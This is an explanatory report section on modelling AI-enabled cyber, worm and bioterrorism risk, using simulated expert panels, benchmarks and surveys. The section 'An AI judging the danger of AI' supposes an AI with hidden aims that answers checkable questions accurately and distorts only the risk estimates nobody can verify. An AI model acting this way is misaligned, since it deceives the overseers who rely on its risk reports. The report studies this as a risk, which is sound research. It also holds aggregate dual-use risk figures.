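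Following its instructions, the language model first identifies the skills a benchmark task requires and what else an AI system with those skills could do for an attacker. It then estimates the risk factor. It sets the lowest and highest plausible values, checks whether its first answer was over- or underconfident, considers what the answer would mean in practice, and gives a final figure with a range. The researchers average the answers from the five profiles. They tried adding a second round, as in a human panel, but dropped it because it did not improve the estimates. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

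Lorenz and Fritz kept the second round and followed the Delphi procedure, with the language model also playing the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber study, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

### Predicting scores that are already known

Nobody can look up the chance that a criminal group with a future AI system will break into a small firm, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, agents try to write working attacks on 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The researchers hid one score at a time, showed the panel the other scores with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing score.

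In the February 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that they fell on a perfectly straight line. The predictions were also not consistently too high or too low, which a high correlation alone would not rule out. In a later version, both models had an average error of under five percentage points on Cybench.

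The BountyBench result is less impressive than it looks because agents find it much easier to repair a flaw than to discover one, so guessing the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. When the researchers removed all the names and left only the numbers, the panels still reached about 0.82. Cybench was a better test. The correlation there was around zero or negative without names and above 0.85 with full descriptions, and most of the gain came from knowing which AI model each agent used.

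The panels might have reproduced Cybench scores from training data, since some were public before the developers trained the two language models. Lorenz and Fritz checked this by asking for the scores without giving any other information. The average errors were 13 and 19 points, roughly three to four times the panels' original errors, so memorisation explains little of the result.

A bigger problem is how the simulated experts reached their answers. In one written explanation, a simulated expert placed an agent below two stronger ones and above a weaker one, and settled on about 30%. This is sensible, but it depends on having a list of similar agents with known scores, and no such list exists for estimating how many people will take up ransomware when AI improves. Lorenz and Fritz accept this limit. They treat passing the test as a necessary condition for using the method, but not as proof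 that it works.

### Which humans the panels agree with

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench pilot, in which two small groups of experts estimated how much AI would help criminals create and deploy malware. Estimates from a panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from those of one human group, Group A, by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

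That is a low bar, given how small and divided the groups were. An estimate that close to Group A must also be at least 11.6 points from Group B on average. GPT-5.1's estimates in effect matched Group A's view that solving puzzles shows an AI system can help with real attacks. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates than Group A. The responses from SaferAI's simulated experts, like those of the more conservative humans, expressed doubt that success on puzzles would help attackers much. The language models differed on the same question as the experts, so their estimates did not resolve it.

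### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

Murray and colleagues compared their simulated experts with the nine human experts on each factor in the ransomware scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

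The experts had limited room to disagree about probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100% and they were given a baseline to start from, whereas quantities have no upper limit. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with their two language models, the problem was again in the quantity estimates, but one of the models erred in the opposite direction. The table shows the median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task in the study, and the bottom row gives the product of the two medians.

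| Risk factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| **Attempts per year** | **2,000** | **12,000** | **8,370** | **157,500** |

GPT-5.1's estimates were about 30% lower than the human experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's were about 13 times higher. Murray and colleagues warn that their simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk. The table suggests that this warning applies to the language model they used, not to language models in general, so a modeller can't correct for the problem by scaling up every simulated estimate.

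### What this does to the total

Errors in the probabilities and the quantities both multiply, but the errors in the probabilities are small and so matter less. If the probabilities of five steps in an attack were each 6% too low, the total risk would be 27% too low. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 50% too low, the total would be an eighth of the correct figure. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' estimates did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

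The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. This further lowers the total, because their distribution had fewer extreme values to raise its mean. The humans' distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the middle half of the outcomes. That tail also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable, as one would expect when people are asked about something nobody has seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

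The effect can even make AI appear to help defenders. In two of the other scenarios, the estimated risk with current AI was below the baseline for two reasons. The simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the very lopsided baseline ranges, and this difference alone reduced the average.

Simulated estimates sometimes fell as the AI system in the question became more capable, even though the instructions stated that the system could also solve every easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest explanations other than a simple mistake. The language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant a task was to the attack, or they may have reflected the tasks' difficulty better than the researchers' ranking did. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give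 steadily rising answers whether or not they had reason to.

### Five experts or one

Averaging can't remove errors that all the experts share, so it matters how much the simulated experts differ, which Lorenz and Fritz measured. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, two profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same profile on two different language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between profiles fell to 0.5 points. In the repeat of the Cybench pilot, replacing all five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only 2 to 3 points.

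If n experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between simulated experts were 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, five of them would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and fifty about as much as 1.24. Writing more expert profiles would therefore add almost nothing. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread of estimates in the first round and the differences between language models, which are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of the final estimates.

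Using language models from several companies should help, but the models can still make the same mistakes. The briefing for the ransomware exercise said that victims pay 30% of the time and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the amount paid when a victim does pay, and the human experts gave those. But four of the five experts simulated by each language model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

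The second round made this worse for Claude Opus 4.1. The one simulated expert that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier. When the researchers reworded the question, every estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

Supporters of simulated panels can fairly point out that the researchers found the cause and fixed it without calling nine people back to a meeting. However, they found it in the language models' intermediate reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations didn't mention the multiplication. Written explanations were no more useful for the number of criminal groups. Both language models cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, yet one estimated 27 groups and the other 175, and an auditor who read only the explanations couldn't tell why.

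### Agreement is not accuracy

Even a perfect imitation of human experts would repeat their mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A simulated panel that agreed with those participants would have scored well on agreement with experts, but its forecast would have been wrong by more than five years.

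Murray and colleagues reply that language models only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because the savings would let modellers collect far more estimates. This is a good argument for the probabilities, where the models' estimates are close to the forecasters', but it doesn't yet work for the quantities, which can change the total more than everything else combined.

### An AI judging the danger of AI

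Developers' interest in low risk estimates could also affect simulated experts, because a developer could unintentionally train a language model to view its products favourably. The results so far don't show a simple bias of this kind, since Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most alarming figures in the table. But a company that picked its estimator after seeing the results could choose between 8,370 and 157,500 attempts a year. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the company to name the language models and publish the instructions in advance, and to report every result.

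The objection is stronger when the risk is loss of control. An AI system that was hiding its aims would have a reason to understate the danger. Tests with known answers would not expose it, because it could predict benchmark scores accurately and distort only the estimates that nobody can check. Using another company's language model makes such distortion less likely, but only if that model is trustworthy.

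### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Language models are reasonably good at forecasting ordinary events. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024 in which systems built on language models approached the accuracy of human crowds. One system looked up relevant documents, and the other combined several models. Developers have replaced those systems several times since, so today's are probably more accurate.

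Those studies used questions that events later settled. Many risk factors are never settled, and the evidence that skill carries over to them is weak. Lorenz and Fritz compared language models with a third human study, in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%, which shows that the estimates respond to evidence, but nobody knows whether they moved by the right amount.

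Forecasting skill is most likely to carry over to risk factors that resemble recorded quantities. Modellers can test this with Cooke's calibration questions, and a language model can answer hundreds of them in an afternoon. Some of the hypothetical questions will also become testable. For example, once criminals have an AI system that reliably solves the hardest benchmark task, researchers can compare the actual number of ransomware groups, at least roughly, with the estimates of 27, 30 and 175.

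Until then, it is easier to justify using simulated panels to prepare for human ones than to replace them. For $11, a modeller can find out which questions are ambiguous and for which factors the language models' answers differ most, and then spend the $10,000 on asking people about those.

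## Cyber attacks: nine models and a survey on worms

Cyber attacks are a good place to try quantitative risk modelling because they happen every day and some of them leave records. The fullest attempt so far is SaferAI's cyber study of December 2025, in which Murray and colleagues estimated the annual damage from nine kinds of attack at three levels of AI ability. The attackers have either no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, or a hypothetical AI that can solve nearly every task in two benchmarks.

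The estimated damage mostly rises from each level to the next. The size of each rise is far less certain, partly because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine attacks and a language model estimated it for the other eight.

### The nine attacks

Murray and colleagues worked with four cybersecurity experts over several rounds to narrow the possible combinations of attacker, target and method to nine. The last column of the table shows how the estimated damage with late-2025 AI compares to the baseline.

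| Attacker | Target and aim | With late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms and regional banks: divert payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, schools, law firms: steal data and demand money | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium firms: steal logins and sell them | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Banks, shops, telecoms firms: knock services offline | Higher |
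| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small firms: ransomware | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large firms: ransomware | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution | Regional power company: cause a blackout | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Major power company: cause a blackout | Higher |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Weapons maker: steal designs | Lower |

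The nine human experts worked on the ransomware attack against small firms. The modellers measure all harm in dollars. They acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure could kill people, but they don't report deaths separately.

It is sometimes hard to decide where a scenario ends. People who steal and sell logins, for example, do little damage themselves, and much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses a login in another attack. The modellers studied the thieves in detail but estimated the buyers' share of the damage only roughly.

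### Setting the baselines

The baseline figures come from police and government reports, security companies and the press. Many are two or three years old, which is an advantage because few criminals were using AI at the time. Murray and colleagues assume that any AI available to attackers in the baseline can't solve even the easiest benchmark task they consider. They cite the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But that is five tasks out of 40, and the easiest Cybench task the human experts considered is the third easiest in the benchmark. GPT-4o could probably solve it, so the baseline isn't clearly separate from the first level of AI help.

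The records are also incomplete. Criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so nobody can calculate a success rate simply by dividing successes by attempts. Sources also give widely different values for supposedly the same statistic.

One expert reviewed each baseline, and the modellers usually accepted the suggested changes. In the test described earlier, a reviewer caught all three falsified probabilities among the twelve he received. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of errors would catch all three about one time in twenty.

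The test also doesn't show whether honest estimates anchor the reviewer, a problem that Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that several experts could each build a risk model and then try to agree on one, although this would cost more.

Errors in the baseline can distort the estimated effect of AI as well as the total. If the baseline assumes that attackers succeed at a step 50% of the time without AI, then AI can at most double the damage by improving that step, but if the true figure is 20%, AI could multiply the damage by five.

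### From a test score to a risk estimate

The modellers wanted benchmarks that experts respected and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring, a clear order of difficulty, and tasks that the best AI models still failed. Multiple-choice questions or marking by a language model ruled out many of the candidates. Cybench and BountyBench met most of the requirements. Murray and colleagues generally used BountyBench for steps involving weaknesses in real software, and Cybench for steps involving cryptography or inventive use of tools.

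BountyBench had no reliable order of difficulty, so the modellers made one. They had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways, merged the lists, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. They then had to decide which was the hardest task that late-2025 AI could solve.

The best AI agent the modellers knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. An attacker might find such an uneven agent more or less useful than one that solves the 14 easiest tasks, but the risk model treats them the same.

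The agent's score was also out of date, because it came from the benchmark's original paper of May 2025 and the public leaderboard had no results for newer AI models. Murray and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated what AI could do in late 2025, although the agent had three attempts at each task, which slightly inflated its score.

The human experts had seen only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the modellers had to use one of those five to represent late-2025 AI in their results. They describe this task as 13th in difficulty, but their list of the five tasks gives its rank as 16th. If the list is right, the task is too hard to represent late-2025 AI under the modellers' own rule.

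### What the human experts disagreed about

The ransomware scenario had ten risk factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so every expert gave 50 best guesses per round, with a range for each. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The upper limit on probabilities explains part of this, but the discussion between the two rounds suggests that the experts also had different ideas about how crime works.

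Some experts thought AI would bring in few new groups because technical skill is not the main barrier. One ransomware organisation had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the group making it. Other experts expected newcomers to operate without such partnerships, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. Some argued that AI would speed up the slowest technical work, while others argued that groups might hold back to avoid attention.

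The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at getting victims to pay. Many found it hard to infer this from the benchmarks. Newer training methods can produce AI models that are much better at technical work without being much better at writing, so a high score on puzzles is weak evidence of skill at negotiation.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Someone with the same information as everyone else has a reason to be less sure when the others disagree. The correlation between distance from the group's average and width of range had a mean of 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts apparently took little account of being outliers, though they may still have been closer to the truth than the group's average.

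One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. In a panel of nine, each person's estimates make up 11% of the simulated results, so slips like these can affect the total.

### Seven rises and two falls

With late-2025 AI, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for the amateur who diverts payments, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help a lot with personalised messages and gathering information about victims. Otherwise, the increase had no clear relation to the attacker's skill. Estimated damage was even higher with an AI that had mastered the benchmarks.

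The factor that contributed most to the results was the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage per attack, depending on the scenario. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts expected the police and a lack of infrastructure to limit attempts.

The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, the estimated number of attackers rose for small firms but hardly changed for large ones. In the power company scenarios, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large companies, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

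Uncertainty grew with AI ability in almost every scenario. All four kinds of factor contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on any one would not narrow the range much.

The estimated risk fell in two models, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, probably more because of the method than because of AI. As the previous section explained, this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But such attackers would presumably stop using a tool that hindered them, and the risk would then return to the baseline. Murray and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The attackers evidently considered AI worth using, though one campaign doesn't show that it makes spies more successful.

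The other cause was the simulated experts' narrower ranges. Suppose the typical ransom without AI is $1 million, and its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from $100,000 to $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.7 million. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the typical ransom to $1.2 million, but gives a narrow, symmetric range from $0.8 million to $1.6 million, with a mean of $1.2 million. The mean ransom in the risk model therefore falls by 55%, even though the expert predicted a 20% increase in the typical ransom.

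Murray and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened to individual factors in three of the other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it. Some of the seven rises are therefore probably too small. This also makes comparisons between scenarios less reliable, because the rise from AI can appear smaller in a scenario with a very lopsided baseline than in one with a symmetric baseline.

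The modellers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They suggest using the results to see which way risks are moving and to set priorities. The general direction looks fairly reliable, but if a government ranked the nine attacks by estimated uplift, the ranking would partly reflect the shape of each attack's baseline.

### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

AI models' scores on Cybench rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to about 20% in early 2025, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic gave it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a dramatic improvement since then in AI models' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The best models have therefore very likely mastered Cybench and may have mastered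 BountyBench, whose tasks are harder. If so, the most capable AI that SaferAI's experts were asked to imagine already exists.

Once AI has mastered both benchmarks, the nine risk models give the same estimate for a system that only just solves the hardest task and for a far stronger one released a year later. Modellers would need harder tests, such as attacks on realistic simulated networks, and would have to ask experts for new estimates each time AI mastered the existing ones.

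The hypothetical case could still differ from the present because Murray and colleagues assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI. They left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them in 2025, but they note that the chance of getting access could be added as another factor. If AI triples the damage a criminal group does, but only one group in five gets unrestricted access, total damage rises by 40% rather than 200%. This factor matters more now that companies restrict the strongest cyber features to selected users.

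### Comparing the estimates with what has happened

The best direct evidence on uplift published in 2026 is a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned and RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

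AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the first questions, and the researchers think AI helped them mainly by getting them started. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

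A lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that AI has no effect. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and AI raised the completion rate from 30% to 48%, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, which is larger than the 18-point effect. On the harder attacks, almost everybody failed with or without AI, so the trial could detect only a very large effect there.

These results are compatible with a modest rise in risk from late-2025 AI, but they don't test SaferAI's figures. The participants were mostly less skilled than the ten professionals in the ransomware scenario. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, while SaferAI's attackers face no refusals. A gain in percentage points also has to be converted into a ratio before it can go into a risk model. An 18-point gain nearly triples a success rate of 10% but raises a rate of 60% by less than a third.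 The trial did not test 2026 models, which are much better at the tasks that nearly all participants failed.

Records of actual losses are even harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues put the cost of cyber crime at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but according to the headline of the article they cite, it could reach $1.2 to $1.5 trillion by the end of 2025. Nobody could detect an extra $20 billion caused by AI in a total that uncertain. Figures for a single kind of attack can also move in opposite directions. Among the study's sources, the cryptocurrency-tracking company Chainalysis reports that ransomware payments fell by 36% in a year, while the security company Check Point reports that ransomware attacks rose by 126% in early 2025. Both could be true if more victims refused to pay.

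Reliable loss figures for 2026 could not confirm SaferAI's hypothetical case alone. Losses might stay flat because the estimates were too high, criminals lacked access to the best AI, or defenders had improved, and if losses tripled, AI would be only one possible cause. A better test would check each factor separately. Investigators could count active ransomware groups and the attacks each carries out, and record how often attackers had used AI. If the number of groups had barely changed after criminals were known to have capable AI, that would be evidence against the forecasts of experts who expected many newcomers.

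There are real cases of AI misuse, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, but no estimate of how much less damage the same attackers would have done without AI. SaferAI's nine scenarios also all start with a human attacker. None covers the behaviour of the AI models themselves, which was the issue in the cybersecurity test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August 2026.

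### A survey about worms

Ratios to a baseline work badly for attacks that rarely happen. If no amateur can carry out an attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero can't show the risk once AI makes the attack possible. SaferAI's method also handles rare, enormous losses poorly. Computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, pose both problems.

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied worms that destroy or lock data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. The researchers estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been far worse, as WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. The researchers think worst-case versions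 could have cost around $100 billion.

Both attacks used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both came within two months of the tools being leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to such worms is making an "elite exploit", a tool that can take over widely used software without the victim doing anything. The other steps are much easier. A lack of willing attackers seems to be less of an obstacle, since lone hackers and small groups released many damaging worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security stopped them.

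Their risk model has only three factors for each of five classes of attacker: capability, willingness and damage. If pᵢ is the chance that class i is both able and willing to launch a major worm in a given year, the expected damage from the first attack is

expected damage = [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)] × damage per attack

A 20% chance of an attack causing $10 billion in damage gives an expected damage of $2 billion. The researchers count only the first attack because it would change what came next, by prompting better defences or inspiring imitators.

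The formula treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which doesn't fit well if AI helps only some of them. If ten hackers are willing to release a worm and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one can is 94%, not 25%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

They also ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents first estimated the risk assuming that AI stopped improving. They then supposed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, they also assumed that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards.

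Under this condition, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such attacks that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The three-factor risk model gave a smaller increase, of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But it covers only the first attack and uses the researchers' own estimate of the damage, so the two results don't contradict each other.

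Dividing tens of billions of dollars by two to five implies that respondents expected at least $2 billion of damage a year even without better AI. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $1.1 billion a year if spread over a decade. The respondents' higher figure may still be reasonable, because a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion attack would add $1 billion a year to the expected damage, even though a given decade would probably pass without one.

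The sample was very small. The researchers invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In the second wave, in December and January, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. The researchers had chosen the experts largely because they were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary but could not discuss their answers with each other. With so few experts, the median could move noticeably if one or two of them changed their minds.

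Events can't test these forecasts either. One set assumes that AI stopped improving in 2025, which it didn't. The other assumes that people could freely download an AI with a dangerous ability, which Halstead and Righetti don't think has happened. Neither assumption matches 2026, so whether a $10 billion worm attack happens this year would not show which estimates were good.

Respondents also estimated how much two precautions would reduce the risk: keeping the AI under the developer's control with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought each would help, but estimates varied widely. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, and others noted that skilled attackers could probably get around the safeguards.

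The focus on elite exploits could also be too narrow. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype AI-driven worm that doesn't depend on a single weakness. They built it in an isolated virtual environment, so it doesn't show how well such a worm would spread through real networks. If the approach works outside the laboratory, an attacker might not need an elite exploit, and a risk model that treats one as essential would leave out this kind of attack.

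The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. These forecasts predate Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at developing exploits surprised many people. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look too late, and can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet the condition. A trial could test this by giving moderately skilled hackers three months with such a model under controlled conditions. RAND has run the most similar trial so far, but it used older models and much shorter tasks.

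## Engineered epidemics: from test results to expected deaths

Nobody acting alone has ever deliberately started an epidemic, so there is no historical data for estimating how often it might happen or how much AI would increase that rate. AI developers still test whether their models could help someone start one, and they have to decide what a worrying result would mean. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts such a result into expected deaths per year. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, also co-wrote the study of computer worms.

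Righetti considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Lone wolves are among the least capable attackers today, so AI could make more difference to them than to a state laboratory. Because the model leaves out states and larger groups, he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

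### Six factors and their sources

The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: biologists with a PhD and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (here called science graduates), and everyone else. Each group includes only people who could afford the equipment. The number of people in each group is one of the best-documented factors. Righetti took it from American degree records, adjusted it for age and wealth, and scaled it up to the whole world.

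*Laboratory success* is the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. Some of the experts he interviewed doubted that even a trained biologist could do it outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could. He found only one earlier numerical estimate, which gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. A survey of experts and superforecasters implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates, and he settled on 20% and 1%.

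These chances depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent planning attacks and, as a rough check, at how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that of the people who would spend a month on such an attack, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. But most of the science graduates' estimated successes came from people who persisted for at least a year. To raise the average chance of success much, AI would have to help the many people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

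*Operational success* is the chance that someone who could succeed in the laboratory would also succeed in the real world, without being caught. Terrorists succeeded in 45% of 581 recorded attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. Righetti also considered plots to assassinate American presidents, of which 2 in 32 at least injured the target, and major heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. His tables give 65% for biologists and 26% for the other groups. He had raised the second figure because novices who pass the laboratory stage are probably unusually able, like the skilled attackers in the ransomware example. (He writes in the text that he raised it to 50%, and his summary tables label this factor as the share of people caught or stopped. His totals fit only if the figures are success rates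 and the novices' rate is close to 26%.)

*Intent* is the number of people per million who would try in a given year. Righetti counted about two cases in thirty years in which someone might have tried to cause an epidemic if able, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million for science graduates. Assassination attempts on presidents suggest about 0.1. The survey answers for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100, and he thought some were unreasonably high. He chose 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for biologists, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work.

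*Escalation* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti puts it at 20%, based mainly on private conversations with experts, and withholds the details because they are sensitive. The survey answers on this point fell into two opposed clusters, so he gives them little weight. For the last factor, deaths per epidemic, he uses 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on natural pandemics.

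### What the assumed test result changes

Righetti then supposes that, in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months from 1% to 11%. In a second hypothetical study, AI helps such people produce attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates "satisfactory". He also assumes that no safeguards are in place.

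On these assumptions, the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The table shows the central values behind the increase. Its bottom row is the product of the four factors above it, which is the yearly chance of a successful release by each group.

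| | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Chance of a release per year** | **0.6% → 1.2%** | **0.16% → 3.4%** | **0.05% → 1.0%** |

Adding up the bottom row and multiplying by the 20% chance of escalation gives 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, very close to the results of Righetti's simulation. Biologists account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, while science graduates account for about 60% of the risk with it.

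The imagined trial measures only one number in the table, the 11%. Changing that number alone would raise the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI able to help science graduates this much would double biologists' success rate and multiply everyone else's by ten, which together bring the probability to 0.68%. He then doubles intent in the two less expert groups, because more people might try something that had become easier, and the probability reaches 1.1%. The second study changes nothing in the table, because Righetti assumes that better planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the people who newly pass the laboratory stage.

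In a further scenario, AI also helps find more dangerous viruses. The probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year because Righetti assumes the resulting epidemics would be deadlier.

### Why the deaths don't multiply out

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the 2,000 that Righetti reports. The figures differ because 2.5 million is roughly the mean of a lognormal distribution that runs from 100,000 to 10 million, while 2,000 is the median result of his simulation. The distribution's median is only 1 million, and multiplying that by 0.15% gives 1,500. Rounding and the exact curves he used probably account for the remaining difference.

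This matters because "expected deaths" normally means the mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, Righetti's ranges imply a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At his figure of $8.75 million per death, the estimated harm would rise from about $100 billion a year to more than $400 billion.

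### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. They gave a range for each factor, saw what their answers implied, and could then adjust their final estimates. With AI, their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths per year rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his draft, including his numbers, before giving their own. They also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The reviewers' median for the number of people able to make a virus with AI's help was 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. Their median probability tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. A group's median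 answers to separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, which is a good reason to look at each reviewer's full set of answers.

### Passing the virology test

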